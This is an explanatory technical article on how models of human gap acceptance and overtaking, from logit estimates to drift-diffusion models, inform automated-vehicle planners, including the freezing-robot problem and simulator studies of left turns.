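# Human driver models for automated vehicle planning in overtaking and gap acceptance

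## Gaps, overtaking and the planner's problem

Gap acceptance is a driver's decision either to move into or across another vehicle's path before that vehicle arrives or to wait. Drivers make this decision when they enter a roundabout, join a motorway or overtake on a country road. An automated vehicle (AV), in which software makes the driving decisions, has to choose gaps for itself and anticipate whether human drivers will take the gap in front of it. For the second task, researchers have built driver models, which are sets of equations or programs that reproduce or predict what a human driver does.

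TU Delft's *Gap-acceptance theory and models*, a chapter of a traffic engineering course text, describes a driver who estimates how much space the manoeuvre needs and how much is available, and goes if there is enough. Space can be measured in metres or seconds, and the two measures can give different results.

### Three manoeuvres

A driver waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow could judge the gap by distance or by time. The distance gap is the number of metres to the approaching car. The time-to-arrival (TTA) is the number of seconds until that car arrives if speeds stay the same. For a driver standing still, TTA is the distance divided by the other car's speed, so a car 60 metres away arrives in 4 seconds at 54 km/h and in 6 seconds at 36 km/h. TU Delft puts the threshold for a left turn at around 5 seconds. A driver who judged time correctly would therefore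 tend to wait for the faster car and turn ahead of the slower one, while a driver who judged only distance would treat the two alike.

The oncoming car has the right of way here, but the turning driver decides whether to go first. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) describes gap acceptance in general as this kind of conflict over shared space. The paper points out that the vehicle with priority needs to predict the other driver's decision because it may have to brake if that driver goes.

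In a merge, both vehicles are moving towards the same piece of road, often at similar speeds. Their current distance apart matters less than the gap between them when the first reaches the merge point. Priority can also be unclear. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) uses a simulated merge in which two vehicles come out of separate tunnels and approach a common point with no assigned right of way. The drivers can settle who goes first only by speeding up or slowing down.

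Overtaking on a two-lane road is the fastest and probably the hardest case. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle has to use the oncoming lane to pass it. Both the overtaker and the oncoming car are moving, so TTA is the distance between them divided by the sum of their speeds. *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) studies such gaps in a driving simulator, with the slow vehicle travelling at 45 km/h. For a driver following at that speed, a 240-metre gap lasts 6 seconds if the oncoming car is travelling at about 100 km/h, and 10 seconds if it is travelling at about 40 km/h.

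People are bad at telling those two situations apart. According to TU Delft, perception studies show that drivers estimate distances fairly accurately but can hardly estimate the speed of an oncoming vehicle at all. According to the same text, an acceptable gap for overtaking is around 20 seconds, which puts an oncoming car at 90 km/h some 500 metres away. At such distances drivers presumably see how far away the car is and assume a speed typical for the road. The 20-second figure leaves out the overtaker's own motion. For an overtaker at 80 km/h, the TTA at 500 metres is about 11 seconds, so comparing figures from different studies requires some care.

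The critical gap is the gap size at which a driver is as likely to accept as to reject. In the simplest models, each driver has a fixed threshold, rejecting every smaller gap and accepting every larger one. Researchers cannot observe this threshold directly. If a driver rejects gaps of 3, 9, 12 and 7 seconds and then accepts one of 19, this shows only that the critical gap is between 12 and 19 seconds. Real drivers are less consistent than a fixed threshold implies, which is one reason for using models such as the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it triggers a decision.

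### Which vehicle is automated, and what "human-like" means

In overtaking, an AV can be either the oncoming vehicle or the overtaker. In the first case, the driver of a human-driven vehicle (HDV) judges the gap to the AV and decides whether to pull out. In the second, the AV judges the gap, and the relevant human drivers are the oncoming driver and the driver of the slow vehicle.

Most cognitive models of overtaking cover the case where the AV is the oncoming vehicle. In the simulator study by Mohammad and colleagues, for instance, participants overtake while an AV approaches, and the models describe the participants' choices. Such a model could help an oncoming AV predict that a car is about to pull into its lane. It is much less useful to an AV planning to overtake, because the human is then the oncoming driver, who decides whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate after the AV has pulled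 out.

An overtaking AV can plan without a model of human decisions. In *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving*, Costa, Cerrito and colleagues (2026) represent an oncoming car by the stretch of road it could physically reach. If the car sends no information about its intentions, their method uses limits on its speed and acceleration to calculate the furthest forward and furthest back it could be at each future moment, and penalises entering the stretch between them. With acceleration limits of ±3 m/s², for example, the stretch is 12 metres long after 2 seconds and 48 metres long after 4. The method is cautious by design and becomes more so as the manoeuvre gets longer, which is awkward for overtaking.

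The phrase "human-like" causes a related confusion because it can describe either a model that predicts people well or a vehicle that drives the way people do. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, list imitation and prediction as separate purposes for a model of human behaviour. The two purposes conflict because human drivers sometimes react late and brake too hard. A model used for prediction has to include these errors, since an AV that never expects them will follow too closely or brake too late, but a vehicle that imitated them would drive worse.

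An AV can drive more like a person without predicting people any better. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, changed its cars' own driving style when it updated their software to make them "confidently assertive", as the company put it. WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview about the change, mentions abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. A planner could also use a very accurate model of impatient drivers to drive patiently around them.

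### From prediction to plan, and how a planner freezes

The planner is the part of an AV's software that chooses its future path and speed. Designs vary, but a common cycle runs like this:

1. Sensors and tracking software estimate where the surrounding road users are and how fast they are moving.
2. A prediction model generates possible futures for them over the next few seconds, often with probabilities.
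3. The planner generates candidate paths for the AV and gives each a cost, which rises with the risk of collision, with delay and with harsh braking or steering.
4. The AV carries out the first moment of the cheapest plan, then repeats the whole cycle with new measurements.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) calls the traditional approach "predict-then-plan", because the predictions are finished before the planner considers any path for the AV. The planner works with P(Y | H), the probability of the other road users' future movements, Y, given everything observed so far, H. This expression does not include the AV's candidate path, X, so the predictions are the same whichever path the planner considers.

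On an empty road this hardly matters. But suppose an AV needs a 3-second gap to merge into a lane where cars follow each other at intervals of 1.5 seconds. The planner predicts that every car will hold its speed, so every candidate path into the lane ends in a likely collision, and the planner chooses to wait. It will keep waiting for as long as the traffic stays dense. A human driver would edge towards the lane to see whether somebody made room. Quite often somebody would, but the planner's predictions don't include that possibility.

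Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, a name that comes from work on crowds. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes how a planner in complex enough surroundings rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements even though a workable path usually exists. Trautman argues that this happens because the planner lacks a model of people making room, so predicting each person more accurately would not address the cause. Even given perfect predictions of where each person would otherwise walk, a planner finds no opening between people walking shoulder to shoulder, although they would step apart for someone who came towards them.

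Trautman tested this with a robot in a Caltech dining hall, over 488 runs. A planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best of the planners that had one, so ignoring cooperation makes a planner less safe as well as slower. Pedestrians are only a rough guide to drivers, because a car cannot step aside and a driver who misjudges another's willingness to yield does so at much higher speed.

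Still, descriptions of the problem on roads look very similar. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) attributes cars that never get to merge, or that get stuck at four-way stops, to planners that treat people as obstacles to avoid. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) widens the definition from complete standstill to include milder failures, such as an AV creeping across an intersection. It notes that performance in one crowd study dropped threefold at densities well below those at which robots stopped in another.

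One response is to let the predictions depend on the AV's plan. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) starts from the observation that an AV's actions change what other drivers do, whether or not its software accounts for this. The planner then uses P(Y | X, H), a separate forecast of what the humans will do for each path the AV might take. Because the driver model in such a planner responds to the AV, the planner can find a merge in which the car behind slows down.

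Mustafa and colleagues warn that conditioning predictions on the AV's path treats the AV as the leader and everyone else as followers. If the modelled drivers always adapt to avoid a collision, pushing in always looks safe, even when real drivers would not give way.

### Two ways to be wrong

A driver model can fail by predicting that a human will wait when they actually go, or the reverse.

If an AV wrongly predicts that a left-turning driver will wait, it keeps its speed and has to brake late and hard, perhaps too late. In the overtaking example above, the vehicles are 240 metres apart and close at 40 metres per second, so each second before the AV responds uses up a sixth of the gap. Markkula and Dogar see this risk in any model whose drivers are too well behaved, because an AV that relies on it will not be defensive enough. The overconfident merge is the same error, since the AV expects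 another driver to hold back when that driver has no intention of doing so.

If the AV predicts that a driver will go and the driver waits, the AV slows down unnecessarily. This usually causes a delay and irritates the passenger. But slowing also enlarges the gap, so a driver who had decided to wait may reconsider, and it becomes unclear who will go first. The AV freezes when it repeats this error in every planning cycle. It keeps predicting that the other cars will go, so it keeps waiting, and the drivers who would have yielded never get the chance to show it.

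The two errors have very different consequences, which affects when the AV should slow. Let p be the probability that the human goes, C the loss from keeping speed when the human goes, and D the loss from slowing when the human waits. Ignoring everything else, slowing has the lower expected loss when p × C > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently when p > D / (C + D). If C is 99 times D, the AV should slow whenever the chance that the human goes exceeds 1%. A vague model that gives nearly every driver a 10% chance of going will therefore make the AV yield to nearly everyone, even if 10% is correct on average. To keep moving safely, the AV needs a model that can identify the drivers who almost certainly will not go. Schumann and colleagues make the same point about prediction in general, arguing that less uncertainty about people lets the planner classify more of its options as safe.

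Better predictions help only if the planner uses them. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) examined planners that combine prediction and planning and found that they generally failed to use even accurate predictions effectively. Much of the improvement came from giving the planner better candidate paths. So a good fit to human data is not enough to show that a driver model will make an AV safer or smoother.

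### What driver models are for

The use discussed so far, prediction while driving, is demanding because the vehicle has a fraction of a second to forecast what a particular stranger will do, based on a few moments of observed motion. Deployed systems do this with large learned models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single component that predicts other road users' behaviour, generates paths for the vehicle and supplies signals for checking those paths.

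Driver models also control the simulated road users in virtual tests. Replaying recorded traffic is an alternative, but recorded cars do not react to the AV. If the AV brakes earlier than the original vehicle did, the car behind it carries on as before and may drive straight through it. Waymo (2026), in a blog post on lessons from its own development, calls replay insufficient for this reason and argues for closed-loop tests, in which the surrounding traffic responds to the AV. Such tests are too easy if the simulated drivers always yield. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, find that popular simulators typically still rely on replay or on simple rules that miss much of the variation between drivers.

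The remaining use of human driver models is as a reference for judging the AV's own behaviour. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no reasonably preventable collision. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation separates preventable collisions from unpreventable ones by simulating how a skilled and attentive human driver would have performed. Broader UN rules adopted in June 2026 call for performance at least as good as a competent human driver's, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Waymo has also built models for this purpose. Its earlier reference model estimated when an attentive person would react to a threat. The newer Reference Driver, which Waymo (2026) presents as a model of a careful and competent human, also simulates how that person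 would update their beliefs as the situation develops and choose between braking and swerving.

One model is unlikely to serve all of these purposes. A reference driver should be careful and competent, but simulated traffic should also include some drivers who are careless and unskilled. Real-time prediction has to be accurate for the particular driver at the junction. Markkula and Dogar propose focusing on the aspects of human behaviour that most affect the outcome of an interaction, and they treat finding those aspects as a research problem. Plausible ranges of speed and braking may be enough for following another car, but their provisional list for merges and lane changes is much longer and includes stable goals, signals of intent and a willingness to accommodate others.

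## What road observations show about the gaps drivers accept

Traffic engineers studied gap acceptance long before anyone needed it for AVs, mainly to work out how many vehicles a junction can handle and where overtaking is safe. Their models build on the comparison described above between the space a manoeuvre needs and the space available.

### Required and available space

Simple mechanics gives a rough estimate of the space needed to overtake. Suppose a driver is following a car that travels at a steady 12.5 m/s (45 km/h). The driver pulls out, accelerates at 2 m/s² and has to gain 45 metres on the slower car to get from behind it to a safe position in front, while an oncoming car approaches at 22.2 m/s (80 km/h). These numbers are assumed for illustration.

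Both cars start at the same speed, so after t seconds the overtaker has gained ½ × 2 × t² metres. Gaining 45 metres therefore takes √45, or about 6.7, seconds. In that time the slower car covers 84 metres, the overtaker 84 + 45 = 129 metres and the oncoming car 149 metres. The overtaker and the oncoming car cover 129 + 149 = 278 metres between them, so a driver who starts with a gap of exactly that length meets the oncoming car just as the pass ends. A margin of 1.5 seconds would add about 72 metres to the gap.

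The result depends heavily on how hard the driver accelerates. At 1 m/s² the pass takes 9.5 seconds and uses 374 metres. Raising the oncoming car's speed from 80 to 100 km/h has less effect, increasing the original figure to 315 metres.

TTA overstates the time available here because it assumes constant speeds, while the overtaker is speeding up. At the start of the original pass, TTA is 278 / (12.5 + 22.2), or 8 seconds, but the cars meet after 6.7 seconds. A TTA of 7 seconds would therefore be too short for this pass, even though the pass takes only 6.7 seconds.

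Real drivers rarely accelerate as hard as they can, and TU Delft notes that most use more distance than such mechanical calculations require. In *Passing Behavior on Two-Lane Roads*, Llorca and Farah (2016) found that drivers passing a car on Spanish roads spent 7.2 seconds in the oncoming lane on average and covered 172 metres there. The cars they passed averaged 67 km/h, faster than the one in the example.

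### Estimating a threshold that nobody can observe

Researchers have to infer the critical gap from drivers' choices. The 1985 edition of the American *Highway Capacity Manual* defined it as the median accepted gap, a shortcut that can overestimate it. In an invented example from TU Delft, drivers' true critical gaps are spread evenly between 7 and 13 seconds, with a median of 10, and the drivers meet equal numbers of gaps of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 seconds. The median accepted gap is about 12 seconds, because every driver accepts the longest gaps.

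Raff's 1950 method also uses the rejected gaps. Its estimate is the length at which the number of shorter gaps that drivers accepted equals the number of longer gaps that they rejected. In TU Delft's example, this happens at 10 seconds, with ten gaps on each side, which is the correct answer. But the estimate still depends on the traffic. If the same drivers met twice as many 7- and 9-second gaps, it would fall to about 9.7 seconds.

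Maximum likelihood estimation finds the distribution of critical gaps that makes the observed choices most probable. The driver from the previous section rejected gaps of up to 12 seconds and accepted one of 19. If F(g) is the share of drivers whose critical gap is below g, the probability that a driver's critical gap lies in that range is F(19) − F(12). This probability is 0.70 under one S-shaped distribution with a median of 15 seconds, and 0.26 when the same curve is moved to a median of 10 seconds, so the first fits this driver's choices better. The method multiplies these probabilities over all drivers and selects the curve with the highest product. TU Delft cites a comparison on simulated data, where the true answer was known, in which many well-regarded methods failed but maximum likelihood did not.

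A logit model, also known as logistic regression and still a common baseline for newer prediction models, gives each gap a probability of acceptance:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(c₁ − c₂ × g))

Here g is the gap in seconds, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that the researcher fits to the data, usually by maximum likelihood. The probability is 50% when the exponential equals 1, which happens when c₁ − c₂ × g = 0, so the critical gap is c₁ / c₂. If c₁ = 6 and c₂ = 0.4, the critical gap is 15 seconds, and the model predicts that drivers accept 12% of 10-second gaps and 88% of 20-second gaps. Halving both constants leaves the critical gap at 15 seconds but flattens the curve, changing these percentages to 27% and 73%.

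The model can include other influences as extra terms. If a waiting time of w seconds adds a term −0.01 × w inside the exponential, the critical gap becomes (6 − 0.01 × w) / 0.4, which falls from 15 seconds with no wait to 13.5 seconds after a minute's wait.

A logit curve fitted to several gaps per driver sits too far towards long gaps, because cautious drivers reject many gaps before accepting one and so supply more than their share of the data. TU Delft shows this pattern in an Australian study of cars overtaking long trucks.

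The estimated critical gap depends on the method used to calculate it. Sharma, Chakroborty and Chakraborty (2025), in *Modeling gap acceptance behavior allowing for perceptual distortions and exogenous influences*, filmed 2,694 vehicles turning across oncoming traffic at two sites in India and applied four methods to the same data. At the Kanpur site, Raff's method gave a critical gap of 3.70 seconds and a standard maximum-likelihood method gave 4.61 seconds. Their own model, in which drivers misjudge the length of gaps, gave 4.40 seconds.

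To compare the four estimates, they used each one to predict drivers' average wait. The observed average was 5.3 seconds, while Raff's estimate predicted 3.4 seconds and their own predicted 4.9. The standard maximum-likelihood method could use only about 75% of the data because it assumes drivers are consistent, and so excludes those who accept a gap shorter than one they have already rejected.

### Speed, sight and road geometry in overtaking

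A driver who stays behind a slow car may not want to overtake it. Farah and Toledo (2010), in *Passing behavior on two-lane highways*, therefore multiply the probability that the driver wants to pass by the probability that a driver who wants to pass accepts the gap. If these are 50% and 40%, the model predicts a 20% chance of a pass. A model without the first probability would count drivers who didn't want to pass as having rejected the gap, and would overestimate the critical gap.

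Toledo and Farah's *Drivers' passing behaviour on two-lane highways* uses data from a driving simulator rather than from roads. It reports that 100 drivers encountered 14,654 gaps and completed passes in 696 of them, or 4.7%. The speeds of the passing, front and oncoming vehicles had the largest effect on which gaps drivers accepted. Critical gaps were longer when the vehicle in front was faster or was a truck, when the driver's own speed was lower, and when the road curved more sharply. Younger drivers accepted shorter gaps, while gender made no significant difference.

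A faster oncoming car reduced the critical gap in seconds but increased it in metres. Participants seem to have allowed for the car's speed, but not enough, because the result falls between what they would have done by judging distance alone and by judging time correctly.

Accepting a gap does not always lead to a completed pass. Farah (2016), in *When Do Drivers Abort an Overtaking Maneuver on Two-Lane Rural Roads?*, went back to the same experiment and found that drivers abandoned 116 of 670 overtaking attempts. Her logit model predicts whether a driver who has pulled out will finish, so its coefficients describe a later decision than gap acceptance:

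| Variable | Coefficient | Effect on the odds of completing the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.037 per second | 10 s more: up 45% |
| Speed of the vehicle in front | −0.097 per m/s | 5 m/s faster: down 38% |
| Total waiting time | 0.00317 per second | 100 s more: up 37% |
| Driver's desired speed | 0.059 per m/s | 5 m/s faster: up 34% |
| Male driver | 0.628 | up 87% |

By these figures, it takes about 13 extra seconds of gap to offset a vehicle in front that is 5 m/s faster. Road studies cited by Farah found that drivers abort between 0.8% and 7% of passes, well below the 17% in the simulator. She suggests the simulator rate was higher because people take more risks when no real collision is possible, and because the simulator offered an unusual mix of gaps. Even so, an oncoming AV that sees a car pull out cannot assume that the car will complete the pass.

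The best road evidence comes from Spain, where Llorca, Moreno and colleagues (2015) recorded 1,752 passes on ten roads for *Development of a new microscopic passing maneuver model for two-lane rural roads*. They filmed some passes from fixed positions and others from instrumented vehicles that they drove slowly enough for people to want to overtake. They estimated the critical gap with a probit model, which resembles a logit but takes its S-shape from the normal distribution. The mean was 17.9 seconds, close to TU Delft's figure of around 20, and the standard deviation was 8.6 seconds. With that spread, about one driver in six would accept a gap of 9.3 seconds, and about one in six would refuse a gap of 26.5 seconds. Some of the spread may come from drivers who did not want to pass, since the model does not account separately for whether a driver wants to.

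The mean critical gap was 26.5 seconds when drivers could see an oncoming car, but only 15.8 seconds when a bend or crest limited their view. The second figure was calculated as if a car were about to appear at the furthest visible point. Drivers apparently treat an empty stretch of road as safer than one with a car at the far end, although a car may be just out of sight. This is a problem for an oncoming AV, because drivers are most willing to pull out before they and the AV can detect each other.

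Llorca and Farah compared 848 gaps that drivers met on Spanish roads with about 6,600 from the Farah and Toledo simulator experiment. Drivers spent similar times in the oncoming lane when passing cars, 7.2 seconds on the road and 6.7 in the simulator. But simulator drivers left an average of 3.4 seconds before meeting the next oncoming car, compared with 9.4 on the road, and their critical gap was shorter. The simulator drivers were also younger and lived in a different country, so the simulator may not explain the whole difference. The direction of the effects found in the simulator is probably more reliable than the sizes of the gaps.

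### Impatience and differences between drivers

The gaps drivers accept can lengthen or shorten as they wait. In a Canadian study of left turns that TU Delft summarises, each additional 10 seconds in the queue shortened the accepted gap by 0.2 seconds. Once drivers reached the front, accepted gaps lengthened with waiting time for the first 30 seconds, then shortened. A vehicle waiting behind shortened the accepted gap by 0.2 seconds, and passengers in the car lengthened it by 0.3 seconds.

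Sharma and colleagues found a much larger effect. At Kanpur, the critical gap for four-wheeled vehicles facing a car or larger vehicle fell from 6.9 seconds on arrival to 4.0 seconds after a 10-second wait. Most of the drop came as soon as drivers had to wait at all, which is hard to explain by impatience. The researchers attribute it to drivers judging gaps more confidently once they have stopped.

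Bold drivers leave early, so those still waiting after a minute tend to be cautious, which can hide impatience in pooled data. The best way to detect impatience would be to follow individual drivers over several gaps.

Theoretical models can assume impatience. Abhishek, Boon and Mandjes (2018), in *Generalized Gap Acceptance Models for Unsignalized Intersections*, give each type of driver or vehicle a critical gap that can shrink after every failed attempt. They also combine two older assumptions about how a driver's critical gap varies. "Consistent" drivers keep the same critical gap throughout, while "inconsistent" drivers draw a new one at random for each attempt.

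An AV that offers a 12-second gap can expect a consistent driver who has just rejected a 15-second gap to wait, but an inconsistent driver's earlier rejection doesn't help predict the next choice. Real drivers are presumably somewhere in between, but it is difficult to separate variation between drivers from variation in one driver's choices. Sharma and colleagues recount that Daganzo tried in 1981 and concluded that the problem seemed "inherently inestimable".

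There is better evidence that drivers differ in a stable way. Toledo and Farah included a term for each driver's unmeasured traits and found that the drivers who most wanted to pass also accepted shorter gaps. They interpret the term as a mixture of aggressiveness and skill. An AV has little chance to measure either trait in an unfamiliar driver it meets on a country road.

### Predicting a safe sight distance

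Bauske and Fleig (2025), in *You Shall Not Pass*, built an assistant that warns drivers when they cannot see far enough ahead to overtake safely on a country road. Car sensors reach about 250 metres, which is often not far enough to detect an oncoming vehicle in time, so the assistant assumes that one is always coming. While the car is moving, it estimates the distance needed to overtake and compares this with the length of visible road, which it calculates from a 3D map.

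The calculation applies to the point of no return, which Bauske and Fleig place where the centres of the two vehicles are level, because the driver can still drop back before then. The required distance is the sum of three parts:

- the distance the overtaker still has to travel to finish the pass
- the distance the oncoming car covers in the same time
- a safety margin of 1.5 seconds at the two cars' combined speed.

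For the oncoming car the assistant assumes a speed near the top of the usual range, about 124 km/h where the limit is 100.

Bauske and Fleig tested the assistant in a virtual-reality simulator, analysing 19 drivers and recording 576 completed overtakes. With the assistant, drivers followed the vehicle in front for longer before passing, but the ratio of available to required sight distance at the point of no return did not improve.

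One likely reason is that the assistant's predictions were based on drivers overtaking at no more than 105 km/h and using 80% of the available acceleration. In fact, their top speeds averaged 128 km/h and they often pressed the accelerator to the floor, so they reached the point of no return earlier than predicted. When Bauske and Fleig assumed full acceleration and removed the speed cap, the typical error in predicting that moment fell almost to zero, even with the simplest acceleration model. They made this correction on the same drives that had revealed the problem, so it still needs a test on held-out data. They also raise the design question of whether a safety system should plan for its driver to break the speed limit.

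### Which gap, but not when

An AV can use statistical gap-acceptance models to estimate roughly how likely an average driver is to take a particular gap. The models were fitted to encounters with human-driven or simulated vehicles, so they cannot show whether people behave differently towards AVs, for example by cutting in more readily in front of a Waymo car. More fundamentally, they do not describe how a driver's decision develops over time.

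In *Evaluation of the Passing Process on Two-Lane Rural Highways*, Polus, Livneh and Frischer (2000) filmed about 1,500 passes, partly to measure the delay between the arrival of a suitable gap and the start of the pass. But a logit model does not represent this delay. It gives a gap the same probability of acceptance whether the driver decides in half a second or in three.

Running a gap acceptance model repeatedly can inflate the predicted chance that a driver goes, if the planner treats each result as a new, independent decision. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a driver will accept a gap, and the planner runs it ten times a second. The predicted chance that the driver has accepted the gap reaches 65% after one second and 96% after three, even if nothing about the situation has changed.

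The problem is harder when the approaching vehicle changes speed. In the earlier case, a driver is following at 45 km/h with an AV 240 metres away, which gives a TTA of 6 seconds. After 2 seconds the TTA is down to 4. If the AV now slows to 40 km/h, the TTA rises to nearly 7 seconds, ignoring the time spent braking. The model has no rule for choosing among these values or combining them, yet the driver has seen the whole sequence and may already have started to pull out. Mohammad, Zgonnikov and Farah assessed existing gap-acceptance models for overtaking encounters that change in this way, and judged that models of the cognitive process behind the decision were the most suitable.

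## Left-turn experiments and the drift-diffusion model

In the drift-diffusion model, a person gradually adds up noisy evidence for one of two options over the other and commits once the total is large enough. Psychologists have mostly used the model for quick laboratory choices, such as judging whether a string of letters is a word. *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy* points out that people in such tasks decide both what to respond and when they are ready to respond. An oncoming AV needs to predict both whether a left-turning driver will go and how soon.

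### How one process produces a choice and a response time

Suppose a driver is waiting to turn left when an oncoming car comes into view. Let x be the evidence the driver has accumulated so far, with positive values favouring going and negative values favouring staying. Before the driver has assessed the gap, x is at its starting point, which is 0 for a driver with no initial preference. It then changes from moment to moment:

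dx = v dt + σ dW

The drift rate, v, is the average speed and direction in which evidence builds up. It is positive for a comfortable gap and negative for a tight one. The term σ dW is random noise of strength σ and represents moment-to-moment fluctuations in how the driver perceives the scene.

If v and σ are both 1, then in each hundredth of a second drift adds 0.01 and noise typically adds or subtracts about 0.1. At first the noise dominates, but its random steps partly cancel out, so after 4 seconds drift has contributed 4 and noise typically only about 2. Someone who gathers evidence for longer therefore judges more reliably.

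The process ends when x reaches a decision boundary. The driver goes if x reaches +b and stays if it reaches −b. The measured response time is longer than the time x takes to reach a boundary, because the driver also has to see the car and move a foot. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* divides response time into time for perception, decision and movement. Non-decision time is the perception and movement time combined.

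When the drift rate and boundaries are constant, the starting point is 0 and σ is 1, both predictions have simple formulas:

P(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × v × b))

mean decision time = (b / v) × tanh(v × b)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. With a drift rate of 0.5 and boundaries at ±1, the driver goes 73% of the time and takes 0.92 seconds on average to decide. Doubling the drift rate raises the probability of going to 88% and cuts the average time to 0.76 seconds, since clearer evidence makes people more consistent and faster. Doubling the boundaries instead also gives 88%, but the average decision takes 3.0 seconds.

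A driver with clear evidence and a cautious driver both go 88% of the time, so they can be told apart only by their response times, not their choices. The formula for P(go) is the logit model from the previous section if the drift rate is proportional to how far the gap exceeds a critical value. The drift-diffusion model adds a prediction about response times, which experiments can test.

A shifted starting point also affects both predictions. If x starts halfway to the "go" boundary and the evidence is neutral, the driver goes 75% of the time, and "go" decisions come sooner than "stay" decisions because x has a shorter distance to travel.

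### Sixteen drivers and nine kinds of gap

Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, tested the model on left turns in a driving simulator. Their 16 participants, aged 22 to 34, sat in front of a 65-inch screen and used a consumer steering wheel and pedals. Each followed spoken directions through a virtual town to 120 left turns, where they had been told to stop fully at the line. When the driver stopped, an oncoming car appeared across the intersection at a distance of 90, 120 or 150 metres and a TTA of 4, 5 or 6 seconds, then held its speed.

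On real roads, distance and TTA tend to rise and fall together. Combining every distance with every TTA removed this correlation but produced some odd speeds. The car 90 metres and 6 seconds away travelled at 54 km/h, while the one 150 metres and 4 seconds away travelled at 135 km/h in a built-up area.

The researchers analysed 1,878 left turns, having excluded others mainly because the driver had not stopped completely. Drivers turned before the oncoming car ("go") in 47% of them and waited for it to pass ("stay") in the rest. They went more often when TTA was longer and also when distance was greater. At a TTA of 5 seconds, they were more willing to turn in front of a car 150 metres away travelling at 108 km/h than one 90 metres away travelling at 65 km/h, so they did not judge by time alone.

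The result agrees with evidence from real roads. Davis and Swenson (2004) note in *Field study of gap acceptance by left-turning drivers* that traditional models rely mainly on TTA, although drivers struggle to perceive it accurately. Drivers seem to use distance, which they judge better, to support an unreliable estimate of time.

The timing result was new. Zgonnikov and colleagues measured response time from the car's appearance to the first press of the accelerator. Response times averaged about 0.6 seconds and increased with TTA, but there was no evidence that they depended on distance (p = 0.16). The constant-boundary model above predicts the opposite effect of TTA, because a longer TTA strengthens the evidence for going and should make "go" decisions faster.

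### Letting the drift rate and the boundary change

The basic model was not designed for a moving car. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, a meta-analysis of laboratory studies, includes constant parameters among the model's central assumptions. A word on a screen stays the same while someone reads it, but a car travelling at 24 m/s comes 12 metres closer in half a second. Zgonnikov and colleagues therefore made the drift rate follow the gap:

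drift rate = α × (TTA + β × d − θcrit)

Here d is the distance to the oncoming car, and the model uses the current values of TTA and d at each moment. The starting point is 0 and the noise strength is 1.

They also let the boundaries collapse as the car approaches:

boundaries = ± b₀ / (1 + exp(−k × (TTA − τ)))

When TTA is long, the boundaries stay near ±b₀ and the driver can take time to gather evidence. As TTA shrinks, the boundaries move toward 0, so the driver decides with less evidence. The boundaries in this model collapse with the time left before the car arrives, which is what limits the driver, whereas those in most earlier collapsing-boundary models collapse with the time elapsed since the trial began.

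Non-decision time is normally distributed across turns. The model has eight parameters in all. The values in the table are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Parameter | What it controls | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| α | How strongly the gap affects the evidence, relative to noise; at 0 the choice is random | 1 |
| β | How much a metre of distance counts compared with a second of TTA | 0.05 |
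| θcrit | The value of TTA + β × d at which the evidence favours neither option | 10 |
| b₀ | The height of the boundaries when there is plenty of time | 1 |
| k | How sharply the boundaries close in as TTA falls | 1 |
| τ | The TTA at which the boundaries are at half of b₀ | 4 s |
| μND | Average non-decision time | 0.2 s |
| σND | Spread of non-decision time between turns | 0.05 s |

With β at 0.05, 20 extra metres of distance count as much as one extra second of TTA. In the middle condition of the experiment, for example, a car appears 120 metres away with a TTA of 5 seconds. The last column shows what the evidence would be without noise.

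| Time since the car appeared | TTA | Distance | Drift rate | Boundaries | Evidence without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.00 s | 120 m | +1.00 | ±0.73 | 0 |
| 0.25 s | 4.75 s | 114 m | +0.45 | ±0.68 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 s | 4.50 s | 108 m | −0.10 | ±0.62 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 s | 4.25 s | 102 m | −0.65 | ±0.56 | 0.13 |
| 1.00 s | 4.00 s | 96 m | −1.20 | ±0.50 | −0.10 |
| 1.25 s | 3.75 s | 90 m | −1.75 | ±0.44 | −0.47 |

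At first the gap favours going, since 5 + 0.05 × 120 is 11 and the critical value is 10. The evidence rises for just under half a second, until the car is close enough to turn the drift rate negative. Without noise, the evidence peaks at 0.23, well short of the "go" boundary, then falls and reaches the "stay" boundary after about 1.2 seconds, so the driver rejects a gap that was acceptable at first.

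Noise changes the outcome on many turns. Over half a second it typically moves the evidence up or down by about 0.7, almost the initial distance from the starting point to either boundary. If it has added 0.4 by then, the total is 0.63 and the driver decides to go. The driver presses the accelerator after another 0.2 seconds of non-decision time, when the car is 103 metres away. If the noise has instead subtracted 0.4, the driver is still undecided at half a second and the drift is now towards staying.

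The drift-diffusion model treats the choice as a single decision that ends once, so a planner using it avoids the inflated predictions that come from running a logit model repeatedly. A driver who has not moved after a second becomes less likely to go as the oncoming car gets closer.

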